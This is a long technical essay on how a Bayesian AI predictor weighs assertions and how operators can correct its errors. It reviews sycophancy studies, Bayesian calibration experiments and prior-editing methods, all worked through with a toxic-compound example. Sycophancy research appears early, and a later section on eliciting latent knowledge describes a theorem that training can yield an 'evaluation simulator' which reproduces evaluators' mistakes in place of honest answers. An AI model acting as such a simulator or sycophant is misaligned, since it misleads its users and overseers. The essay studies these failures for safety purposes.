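| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 rejected most suggestions from apparently trustworthy sources, including correct ones, although it looks like the better model when judged only on how it handled the user's suggestions. Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept corrections from other sources. The reductions for the user and for other sources were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models). Disabling 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in two small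 open models also made those models less responsive to reliable sources.

A low sycophancy score is therefore poor evidence that a model weighs claims well, because the model may rarely change its answers, whatever people tell it.

### Comparing the shift with Bayes' rule

Researchers can tell whether a model changed its confidence too much only if they know how much it should have changed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, designed an experiment that let them calculate this. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice attributed to another language model and told it how accurate that model was, from 50 to 100 percent. They had invented the adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy freely. They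 calculated Gemma's confidence before and after the advice from its internal scores.

When Gemma could not see its first answer and the advice contradicted that answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. When the advice agreed, the ratio was about 1.1.

Suppose Gemma assigns a 90 percent probability to its answer and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. The odds that the answer is correct should fall from 9:1 to 27:7, a probability of about 79 percent, so Gemma should keep its answer. In the experiment, it switched more than half the time at that level of confidence. On a question with two options, an adviser with 50 percent accuracy provides no evidence. Gemma still switched more than half the time after such advice if its initial confidence was below 77 percent, although random variation in its answers explains some of those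 switches.

Contradictory advice changed Gemma's answer 39 percent of the time when Gemma could see its first answer, compared with 85 percent when that answer was hidden. Even with no advice, seeing its first answer left Gemma's confidence about 21 percentage points too high on average. The first answer came from knowledge Gemma already had, so treating it as further support counts the same evidence twice. GPT-4o also favored its own visible answers and gave too much weight to contradiction.

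An operator who objects to an answer could therefore get a different response depending on whether the answer is still in the conversation. Bayes' rule does not justify the difference, since the operator has supplied the same evidence either way.

Many disputes concern questions that are hard to settle. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models against a standard that doesn't require knowing the truth. The models forecast how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable. Each model gave its prior probability for a claim, its posterior after seeing a piece of evidence, and the probability of that evidence if the claim was true and if it was false. Atwell and colleagues then compared the posterior with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own numbers.

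For example, a model might assign a 0.5 probability to a negotiation ending in agreement, and assign a friendly remark a probability of 0.6 if agreement is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. After the remark, its probability of agreement should be 0.67. If it gives 0.9 instead, it has made an error of 0.23, whether or not the negotiators later reach agreement.

The models made large errors even when the prompt contained no opinions. The root mean square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion changed each model's error by less than 0.06, so sycophancy explains only a small part of the models' departure from Bayes' rule.

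The small overall change combines two opposite effects. When Haiku 4.5 had updated too much on the evidence, agreeing with the user increased its error by 0.03. When it had updated too little, agreeing reduced its error by 0.09. Atwell and colleagues don't count the reduction as better reasoning, because the user's opinion pushed the model in the right direction only by chance.

They also compared "I believe" with the same opinion attributed to someone with a common first name. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of the named person multiplied the odds of the favoured outcome by only about 1.07 for Haiku 4.5, but by 3.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model. These figures assume that the reported logarithms are natural.

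This comparison isolates sycophancy only if the user and the stranger are equally well informed. A user describing their own negotiation may know things a stranger doesn't. The error measure has a similar limitation, because its Bayesian posterior leaves out the opinion and so treats any opinion as worthless evidence.

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on examples of its own answers that came closest to Bayes' rule. The training reduced the user's extra influence from a factor of 3.2 to 1.13, but a stranger's opinion, which had hardly moved the model before, now nearly doubled the odds.

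### Keeping a learned answer against the prompt

Studies differ on whether language models usually follow the prompt or their learned knowledge when the two conflict. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced names in passages with other names, and models kept their learned answer 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent passages that contradicted what models had learned, and the models followed the passages 96 percent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which reports both results, attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

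How much a model relies on a passage also depends on the rest of the prompt. According to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of this research, models readily follow a coherent passage when it stands alone, but favour their learned answer when the prompt contains evidence on both sides. This resembles confirmation bias in people. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that models relied more on learned knowledge as prompts grew longer. Irrelevant extra text shouldn't have this effect on a Bayesian predictor.

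Keeping a learned answer is not always a mistake. When researchers swap the name in a true passage, they usually make it false, so a model that ignores the passage may be right about the world. Ignoring a passage is a clearer failure when someone has told the model to answer from it. *Task Matters* (2025) tested such instructions and found that, on tasks that required some knowledge, every model did worse when the passage contradicted what it had learned than when the two agreed. *GMTW-Ro*, a set of tests in Romanian, found similar difficulties when supplied text conflicted with models' knowledge of the world.

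A passage in the prompt can also interfere with the use of learned knowledge. In *Task Matters*, the passage still affected answers when the instruction was to use only learned knowledge. *Three Regimes* cites an especially large effect, in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about learned knowledge fell from 89.2 to 33.7 percent when the prompt included a plausible contradiction.

These results matter for operators who want to overrule an answer by asking the system to suppose otherwise. Asking what would follow if C were harmless works only if the system keeps to that assumption throughout its answer. An ordinary language model might partly return to its learned belief that C is toxic, or might let the assumption affect an answer that was meant to ignore it.

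### Separating what someone believes from what is true

A predictor that treats assertions as evidence must be able to represent the operator's belief that C is harmless even when the predictor considers C toxic. KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) tests a related ability in language models with 13,000 questions. Some ask whether a statement is true. Others state that a person believes something and then ask whether that person believes it.

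The preprint, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), found that models handled other people's beliefs more accurately (80.7 percent) than the user's own (54.4 percent). The version published in November 2025 covered 24 models, and the table gives its results. The figures for factual statements come from the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), and those for false beliefs come from IEEE Spectrum's *AI's Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*.

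| Task | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a true statement | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Verify a false statement | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Recognize another person's false belief | 95% | 79% |
| Recognize the user's own false belief | 62% | 52% |

Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* gives an example from James Zou, who led the study with Mirac Suzgun. A user tells ChatGPT that they believe humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe humans use. The model explains that the idea is a myth instead of answering 10 percent. It fails to report the user's belief because the claim is false, which is almost the reverse of sycophancy, where a model treats a claim as true because the user believes it.

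Zou concludes that models lack a complete and consistent picture of the person they are talking to. The table suggests a narrower explanation for the newer models, which recognized false beliefs held by someone other than the user 95 percent of the time. They can evidently separate what a person believes from what is true, but often fail to do so when that person is the user. Training chatbots to correct users' misconceptions might produce this pattern, although these figures don't test that explanation.

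The newer models in KaBLE include GPT-4o and o1, which are well behind today's best. An online post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports results for later models on a different, stricter test, which gives credit only if a model correctly answers every variant of a question about what people believe or know. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for humans and 12.3 for GPT-4 in 2023. That is a large improvement, but the tests differ, so it doesn't show whether newer models have stopped making the mistake KaBLE measures.

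### Learning which sources to rely on

In the experiments by Shapira and Kumaran and their colleagues, the prompt described the source or stated its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues' predictor would have to infer a source's reliability from its training data. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that a language model can do something like this.

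Researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on definitions such as "xyz means Cleopatra." Each definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as source names. The training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases, and the answers always agreed with one source's definitions and never with the other's.

The model then trained on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without any questions or answers to show which were right. When the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model made more use of definitions from the source that had been reliable before. The random string was the only cue to which definitions to use, so the model had learned to learn more from one source than from the other.

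The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. It grew when the string was a more dependable sign of accuracy, and disappeared in some tests when the person's name came before the alias. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source. This is hard to explain as simple trust in reliable sources, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues had no explanation for it.

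Together with the later experiments, this suggests that ordinary training can teach a model that some sources deserve more weight than others. But a model can still get the amount of weight badly wrong, as Gemma's reaction to an adviser with 50 percent accuracy shows. Pythia also had question-and-answer pairs that showed which source was right, and a predictor might have no such check on subjects without measurements.

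LawZero, Bengio's organization, says in *The Case for Scientist AI* that marking claims and facts differently in the training data would help remove the pressure to tell users what they want to hear. No published experiment seems to have trained a model with separate syntax for claims and facts and measured whether it then handles false assertions better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues came close, but their random strings distinguished one source of claims from another, not claims from facts.

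Researchers could test the syntax without a finished predictor by training two copies of a small model on the same statements about compounds, with claims and measurements marked differently for only one copy. They could then add false claims about new compounds, some from speakers whose earlier claims had usually matched the measurements and some from speakers whose earlier claims had usually contradicted them. The syntax would prove useful if the copy trained with it came closer to the Bayesian answer for both kinds of speaker. If that copy only resisted every claim more strongly, it would have the same problem as Opus 5, which rejected good corrections along with bad ones.

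## Errors that more evidence does not remove

A predictor could update on every assay and every operator's statement exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still be permanently wrong about compound C. Whether new evidence can correct it depends on the assumptions it started with.

### When different priors stop mattering

In the favourable case, the starting probability hardly matters. Suppose one predictor starts with a probability of 0.5 that C is toxic, another starts with 0.001, and each positive assay multiplies the odds by 19. After three positive results, their probabilities are 0.9999 and 0.87, and after five, both are above 0.999.

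In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind about two observers, P and Q, who watch the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if every event with zero probability for P also has zero probability for Q, then Q is certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event in the stream will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both observers are certain of this. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes the observers who will agree as rational and "not too opinionated".

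The theorem also applies when Q is the true probability distribution and P is the predictor's. The predictor meets the condition if it gives a correct hypothesis some positive prior probability w, because its probability for any event is then at least w times the true one. Bengio and colleagues assume that their hypothesis class contains a correct causal model, and they require every model in the class to have a positive prior probability. If both hold, a predictor that calculated the posterior exactly would eventually forecast the data as well as anyone could.

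This guarantee sets no deadline for agreement and covers only the data that both observers see. Two predictors could agree about every document that historians will ever find and still disagree about why a ruler started a war 500 years ago. Two predictors that exclude the same truth may also converge on the same mistake.

### Claims that start at zero

If the prior gives zero probability to the claim that C is harmless, no number of negative assays can raise that probability, because any likelihood ratio multiplied by zero is zero. If the claim instead starts at one in a million, its probability reaches 0.71 after five negative results.

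The rule that every causal model starts with a probability above zero prevents this error only for models in the class. Bengio and colleagues leave out models in which a cause carries a later date than its effect. This is sensible, but a wrong date can then exclude the true model. Suppose a factual record dates the mix-up of the samples to the day after the assay, when it happened the day before the assay. No model in the class can then use that mix-up to explain the positive result.

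A prior that favours short descriptions can also nearly exclude a hypothesis. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a hypothesis might take 1,000 more bits to describe than its rival, or about 125 characters of uncompressed text. It would then take about 236 results, each as strong as one assay, to make the two equally probable. Evidence could correct this error in principle, but a laboratory might never collect enough.

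The trained network only gives probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so an operator cannot spot a prior of zero by reading the predictor's answers. The operator can learn more by asking how probable it is that C is harmless if 20 independent assays had all come out negative. If the answer barely changes, the prior has probably excluded the claim. Alternatively, the predictor may not be treating the assays as independent, which the operator can check by asking how probable a twentieth negative result is after nineteen others.

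### When the truth is missing from the hypothesis class

A predictor that has excluded the truth still becomes confident as evidence accumulates. Robert Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966) that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each result's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged using the true probabilities.

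Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, but the predictor can consider only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.8. The predictor should come to favour 0.4, because its divergence from the truth is about 0.02, compared with 0.22 for 0.8. Each head halves the odds in favour of 0.4, because 0.4/0.8 is 1/2, and each tail triples them, because 0.6/0.2 is 3. One head and one tail together multiply the odds by 1.5. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, then after 50 heads and 50 tails the odds are 1.5<sup>50</sup>, or about 640 million to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis, and further tosses will tend to raise them.

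If two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. The odds then depend on the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses that difference is typically around 100, which puts the odds at about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 1 for one of the hypotheses. Given enough further tosses, the predictor will become just as confident of the other.

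Compound C could cause the same problem. Suppose C is harmless but fluoresces, and its glow produces a false positive every time the assay is run. If the predictor's class contains only "toxic" and "harmless," with the usual error rates, ten repeats of the assay put the odds at 19<sup>10</sup> to 1 that C is toxic. Two negative results from other kinds of assay reduce the odds only to 19<sup>8</sup> to 1, or about 17 billion to 1. If the class had also included the hypothesis that C is harmless but always triggers the first assay, even with a prior of 0.001, the probability of that hypothesis after the same twelve results would have been 0.55.

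Bengio and colleagues propose a class broad enough that it plausibly contains the truth, but a network of limited size may still never represent the truth. They also assume that every mechanism behind a future event has already operated somewhere in the past. This assumption is reasonable for the laws of physics but riskier for a laboratory that has just changed its equipment, if the predictor has no description of the change at a more basic level.

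### Checking a model from outside

A posterior compares hypotheses with one another, so it can't show that all of them are bad. *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2013) argues that good Bayesian work therefore includes a step other than Bayesian updating. The statistician simulates data from the fitted model, compares them with the real data, and changes the model if the two differ in an important way.

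If the coin's probability of heads were 0.4, 100 tosses would produce 50 or more heads only about 3 percent of the time. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the result is more than six standard deviations from the expected 400. Checking the 0.4 hypothesis against the data in this way reveals the problem, while the odds between 0.4 and 0.8 only make the predictor look more certain.

The predictor could not do this itself even if its developers reserved some probability for "none of the above." That hypothesis does not specify how probable 50 heads would be, so the predictor cannot calculate a likelihood ratio until someone replaces the hypothesis with a definite alternative.

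Operators could check the predictor by recording its forecasts before results arrive. When the predictor is almost certain that a compound is toxic, it should assign a probability of about 0.0025 to the compound testing negative on two further assays of other kinds. Among 1,000 such compounds, two or three would be expected to test negative on both. If forty did, that would suggest that the predictor's hypotheses leave out some common way for the first assay to fail.

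The operator still has to choose what to compare. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails is half heads, as expected from a fair coin, so a check on the total number of heads would miss the pattern. A failed check also does not supply the missing hypothesis. Adding a hypothesis changes the prior, which the next section covers.

### When two hypotheses predict the same data

Even with a complete hypothesis class, the prior alone determines the answers to some questions. If two hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible observation, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so odds that start at 3 to 1 stay at 3 to 1.

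Failing to distinguish two hypotheses is sometimes harmless. For example, Bengio and colleagues point out that their causal models cannot tell whether a mass in kilograms determines the mass in pounds or the reverse. The failure matters much more if one hypothesis is about what is true and the other is about what people would believe.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu sought a way to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its developers cannot observe. They warned that a system that learned from human judgements might instead become a "human simulator," which gives the answers people would accept as true. As long as people judge correctly, it gives the same answers as an honest system.

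Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this worry into a theorem. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system itself considers most probable, given what it observes. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer that the evaluator, the person or mechanism that scores it, would consider most probable. The theorem has three main premises:

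- The system scores a point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and nothing otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some elsewhere.
- The training method is indifferent between systems that answer optimally during training, so for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these premises, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a scoring rule that rewards the most probable true answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same answers are optimal under both rules during training, so a system that follows the second rule can score perfectly there and later make the same mistakes as the evaluator.

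In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. One system learns to predict whether the code is correct, and another learns to predict the engineer's label. Their predictions differ only on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find. The same could happen if toxicologists scored a predictor on 500 familiar compounds and then asked it about compound C, which they were all wrong about because its tube had been mislabelled.

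The result is worse if the evaluator already makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, because every system that answers optimally is then an evaluation simulator. This second theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the circumstances and the system's answers do not affect the facts it is asked about.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers clearly to one of them, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes. These assumptions make honesty easier to define, so the difficulty does not come from unclear questions. But the first theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee honesty when the training method favours neither kind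 of system.

Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. One of them, Ward, is also an author of the 2026 Scientist AI paper. The fit is imperfect because their definition of honesty covers single best guesses, while the predictor gives probabilities. More importantly, the predictor's training objective compares answers with the exact posterior rather than an evaluator's opinion. If it could do this for every question, it would penalize a simulator wherever the posterior differed from what people believe. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior for most questions, so practical training has to rely on the records and on consistency between answers.

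Bengio and colleagues think training would favour reading "C is toxic" literally over reading it as "people would call C toxic." Under the second reading, the predictor would need a more complicated account of how the words relate to measurements, translations and other claims, and a prior that favours short descriptions would make that account less probable. This could be enough, but where no observation separates the two meanings, the choice between them depends entirely on the prior, and the data would not reveal if the prior had favoured the wrong one.

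Inspecting the Explainer's statements would also help, but it would solve only part of the problem, because a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

Model checking can't separate hypotheses that predict the same data. To distinguish them, an operator needs a case in which people's opinion is false and a measurement can show whether the predictor follows the opinion or the truth. For example, developers could collect compounds that toxicologists once considered harmless but later measurements showed to be toxic, and leave those measurements and everything written after them out of the training data. If the remaining records contained clues that the toxicologists had missed, a predictor that estimated toxicity should be more accurate than the old consensus, whereas a human simulator, which predicts what people would say, would repeat that consensus.

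Passing this test would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the predictor might be simulating a better-informed evaluator. Complete feedback would help only once operators had noticed the simulation. Better instruments can also make a hidden fact observable. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. But no instrument will let us observe the motives of a ruler who died centuries ago.

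### A false entry stored as fact

A mistake in the dataset can be harder to correct than a mistake in the prior. The predictor treats every factual record as true, so if the dataset D contains the record x,

P(x | D) = P(x and D) / P(D) = P(D) / P(D) = 1

The probability of a recorded fact x stays at 1 as long as x remains in the dataset, no matter how much data is added. Suppose contextualization has wrongly stored "C is toxic" as a factual record. Twenty negative assays cannot lower the probability that C is toxic, so the predictor has to treat all twenty as wrong.

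The mistake can then spread to beliefs about other compounds. Suppose the predictor initially gives a probability of 0.99 to the assay having its usual error rates and 0.01 to its results being random. A laboratory tests C five times and gets five negative results. For a toxic compound, the probability of five negatives is about 0.0000003 with the usual error rates and about 0.03 with random results. The predictor therefore becomes 99.9 percent sure that the assay's results are random. When another compound, E, tests positive, the probability that it is toxic stays at about 0.5 instead of rising to 0.95.

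The data-quality checks that Bengio and colleagues recommend might flag such a record, but their formal scheme only adds data. An operator can repair the error by removing the false record, along with any copies in other databases, and retraining the predictor. Alternatively, the operator could reclassify the record as a communication act, so that the dataset shows only that a certain source called C toxic. The negative assays could then count against the claim.

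The trained predictor cannot help much in finding the false record, because it has learned to treat that record as certain. Developers could divide the dataset into ten parts and train ten copies of the predictor, each without one of the parts. Each copy would then estimate the probability of the factual records left out of its training. A copy trained on the negative assays but not the false record would give "C is toxic" a very low probability. Real discoveries would also get low probabilities, so someone would have to trace each flagged record to its source before deleting it. Training ten copies of a large predictor would be expensive, but smaller models might catch the most obvious errors.

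### Many reports with one faulty source

False information can also mislead a predictor when every record is accurate. Suppose 100 laboratories measure the dose at which C becomes harmful, and contextualization correctly records all their readings. Each laboratory's own errors have a standard deviation of 10 percent, but all the laboratories calibrate their instruments with the same reference solution, whose strength may differ from its label, typically by 5 percent.

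Let s be the size of the shared error, r the size of each laboratory's own error and n the number of laboratories. The standard error of their average is

√(s² + r²/n)

For 100 laboratories, the uncertainty in their average is about 5.1 percent. A predictor whose model has no variable for the reference solution leaves out s, the error the laboratories share, and calculates 1 percent. With 10,000 laboratories, it would calculate 0.1 percent and become ten times as confident, but the real figure would still be about 5 percent.

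Here the model leaves out the common cause altogether, whereas a model that allows for two operators copying each other has only to estimate how likely that is. Including the common cause would make the predictor suitably uncertain but would not identify the right dose, because a mislabelled solution and a real difference in C's potency could produce the same readings. More readings of the same kind could not distinguish between them.

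Bengio and colleagues expect facts to prevail because one fact can explain many assertions, but a single shared mistake can too. Their premise that the data are informative is more relevant here. As long as every laboratory uses the same faulty solution, more readings will not supply everything that observation could reveal. The source, venue and date of a communication act would not show the problem either, unless someone also recorded where each laboratory bought its supplies.

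An operator who suspects a shared source can look for measurements that do not depend on it. Suppose ten other laboratories prepare their own reference solutions and have individual errors of the same size. If all the errors were independent, the averages of the two groups would typically differ by about 3.3 percent. A difference of 10 percent would suggest a shared fault, though it would not show which group had it. The operator could find out by sending all 110 laboratories a sample whose strength was known from another method, without telling them the strength.

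## What changing the prior does

An operator who traces a mistake to the predictor's starting assumptions may want to change them by hand. Prior editing can mean changing the starting probabilities or adding to the hypothesis class, and the simplest edit changes a single number. Bringing the probability that compound C is toxic from 0.95 to 0.05 takes a factor of 361. The positive assay still multiplies the odds by 19, so the whole factor must come out of the prior odds, which drop from 1:1 to 1:361:

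19 × 1/361 = 1/19

The edited predictor therefore starts with a probability of 1/362, or about 0.003, that C is toxic.

### Evidence that nobody collected

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by each likelihood ratio, so a factor has the same effect whether it enters through the prior or through the data. Dividing the prior odds by 361 has the same effect on C as negative results from two other independent assays, each as strong as the first, even though no laboratory ran them.

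Real evidence can outweigh invented evidence. Suppose ten independent observations come in later, each twice as probable if C is toxic as if it is harmless. Together they multiply the odds that C is toxic by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, raising them from 1:19 to about 54:1, a probability of 0.98. The first eight or nine only cancel the edit. If the operator had set the prior to zero, no number of observations would have raised the probability above zero.

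The design of Bengio and colleagues has no separate prior for whether C is toxic, because its prior covers complete descriptions of the world. The operator would have to divide the prior probability of every possible world in which C is toxic by 361, rescale all the probabilities so they sum to 1, and retrain the network. This changes the probability of the worlds where C is toxic relative to those where it is harmless, but keeps the proportions within each group.

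### Why the edit spreads to other compounds

The edit also changes the predictor's beliefs about the assay. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the assay working, in which case the result is always right. Otherwise the assay is faulty and comes out positive half the time, whatever the laboratory tests. A toxic compound then tests positive with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and a harmless one with probability 0.05, the same rates as before. But a fault now affects every compound. A second compound, E, also started at 0.5 and tested positive.

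Before the edit, C and E each had an even chance of testing positive whether or not the assay worked, so their results left trust in the assay at 0.9. The probability that E is toxic was therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

After the edit, a working assay would call C positive only if C were toxic, which has a prior probability of 1/362. A faulty assay would still call it positive half the time. Trust in the assay becomes

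(0.9 × 1/362) / (0.9 × 1/362 + 0.1 × 1/2) = 0.9/19 = 0.047

and the probability that E is toxic becomes

0.047 × 1 + 0.953 × 0.5 = 0.524

The operator said nothing about E, but the predictor has lost almost everything it had learned from E's test. C's positive result is still in the dataset, and a coherent model that no longer attributes it to C's toxicity must attribute it to the only other possible cause here, a faulty assay.

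In this model, trust in the assay cannot exceed the probability that C is toxic, because a positive result from a working assay means that C is toxic. If the assay had first classified ten known compounds correctly, dividing the prior odds by 361 would leave the probability that C is toxic at 0.98. To lower it to 0.05, the operator would have to divide the prior odds by about 350,000, and trust in the assay would also fall to about 0.05, even though it had classified all ten known compounds correctly.

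If C really is harmless, the assay gave a false result, so some loss of trust is reasonable. How much depends on what else could explain the result. Suppose even a working assay errs at the usual 5 percent rate, and the predictor starts out 99 percent sure that the assay works. The original edit then lowers trust only to 0.91, and E falls from 0.95 to 0.91, because the predictor can attribute C's result to an isolated error.

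Hase and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, which doesn't settle whether both are American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. "C is harmless" also leaves several possibilities open. Suppose that in the first model, where a working assay never errs, the predictor allows a 1 in 100 chance that someone switched C's tube for that of another compound, which is as likely to be toxic as not. If C is harmless, a faulty assay is still about eleven times as probable as a switched tube and a working assay. An operator who edits the prior because the tube was switched would therefore mostly lower the predictor's trust in the assay, while adding the laboratory log that records the switch would not.

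### Setting a belief or stating the strength of evidence

Two standard rules describe how to change a probability when the evidence is uncertain. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, sets the new probability directly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence sets only the strength of the evidence, and the new probability is then calculated with Bayes' rule.

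*The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) shows how much the results of Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's rule can differ. A disease affects 1 percent of people, and a test for it comes out positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who don't. Someone reads a test result in the dark and is 80 percent sure it is positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12 percent probability of disease, and Pearl's gives 3 percent.

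Jeffrey's rule takes 80 percent as the final probability that the test was positive. Pearl's method treats the glimpse as evidence that favours a positive result by 4 to 1. Since only about 6 percent of tests are positive, that evidence raises the probability of a positive result to 20 percent.

An operator could use either rule on C. Under Jeffrey's, the operator orders a probability q for "C is toxic," and any other claim A gets the probability

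q × P(A | C is toxic) + (1 − q) × P(A | C is harmless)

Let A be the claim that the assay works. Given C's positive result, the probability of A is 0.9/0.95, or 0.947, if C is toxic and zero if C is harmless. With q at 0.05, the probability of A becomes 0.05 × 0.947, or 0.047, and E's probability falls to 0.524, both the same as after the prior edit. Virtual evidence of 361 to 1 against toxicity gives the same figures, so neither rule avoids the side effect.

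The rules give different results when the operator repeats a correction or when other evidence arrives. Under Jeffrey's rule, ordering 0.05 twice has the same effect as ordering it once. Entering the virtual evidence twice counts it twice and lowers C to 0.00015. With the ten observations that favour toxicity, virtual evidence gives 0.98 whether it comes before or after them. Jeffrey's rule also gives 0.98 if the order comes before the observations, but if it comes after them, the result is 0.05 and the observations have no effect. Jacobs describes virtual evidence (Pearl's rule) as improving a belief and Jeffrey's rule as correcting it.

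Jacobs admits that it is often unclear which rule to use. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) doesn't settle the matter, but it associates Pearl's rule with a single patient who has had a couple of tests and Jeffrey's with a population that has had many. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) traces the difference to whether one assumes that several pieces of evidence are independent.

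Virtual evidence seems the better choice for an operator correcting a predictor, because the operator has to say how strong the evidence is. Someone can then ask what could justify a factor of 361, which is forty times the factor the predictor gave the operator's assertion alone when it put their reliability at 0.8. With Jeffrey's rule, the operator specifies only the desired answer, which is closer to a direct command.

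### Correcting the assay model

Often the operator's real complaint is about the test. Suppose a chemist finds that C fluoresces and that the assay gives a positive result for every fluorescent compound. The operator can then correct the probability of a positive result to 1 for both toxic and nontoxic fluorescent compounds. The likelihood ratio of C's result becomes 1, so C returns to 0.5. Trust in the assay for other compounds stays at 0.9, and E, which does not fluoresce, stays at 0.95.

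This correction does not bring C to 0.05, and it should not, because the chemist has shown only that the assay provides no evidence about C, not that C is harmless. An operator who edited the prior to get 0.05 would go well beyond that finding and also make the answer about E worse.

The chemist's measurements could also go into the dataset, and the predictor could use them to make the same correction for every fluorescent compound. But this works only if the predictor's hypothesis class includes hypotheses in which fluorescence can trigger the assay.

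### Adding a missing hypothesis

If the class has no such hypothesis, somebody has to add one and decide how probable it was before the assay. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a dish is infected with probability 0.01 if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 0.2 if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. Five infected dishes have a probability of 0.00032 from a careless kitchen and 0.0000000001 from a careful one, so the evidence favours carelessness by more than three million to one. She then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every result positive.

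In ordinary Bayesian updating, the inspector can't consider the idea that the strips are contaminated, because a hypothesis outside her original set has no probability to update. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore reserve some probability from the start for a "catch-all" that covers every hypothesis nobody has formulated yet. A new hypothesis takes its share from the catch-all, and the old hypotheses keep their proportions to one another. If the inspector gives contaminated strips the same prior as a careless kitchen, then after the five results contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, because contaminated strips would be certain to produce those results.

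That figure depends on the prior she picks after seeing the results. If she had considered contamination 10,000 times less probable than a careless kitchen, the odds of contamination would be 3,125 to 10,000, and she should still blame the kitchen. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using objective information where it exists, such as how often strips are contaminated. They also allow her to choose the posterior first and work out which prior would have produced it.

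An operator could abuse that freedom. Suppose the operator adds the hypothesis that C is harmless but always makes a working assay come out positive. If this hypothesis has a prior of 0.1, the probability that C is toxic falls from 0.95 to 0.78. Lowering it to 0.05 would require a prior of 0.90, and an operator who chose that prior to get the desired answer would have to defend the claim that most compounds like C are harmless but test positive on a working assay.

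The table compares these corrections in the model where a fault in the assay affects every compound.

| Correction | C is toxic | Assay works | E is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Divide C's prior odds by 361 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.524 |
| Set C to 0.05 by Jeffrey's rule | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.524 |
| Enter virtual evidence of 361 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.047 | 0.524 |
| Correct the assay model for fluorescent compounds | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
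| Add "harmless, but triggers the assay" with a prior of 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

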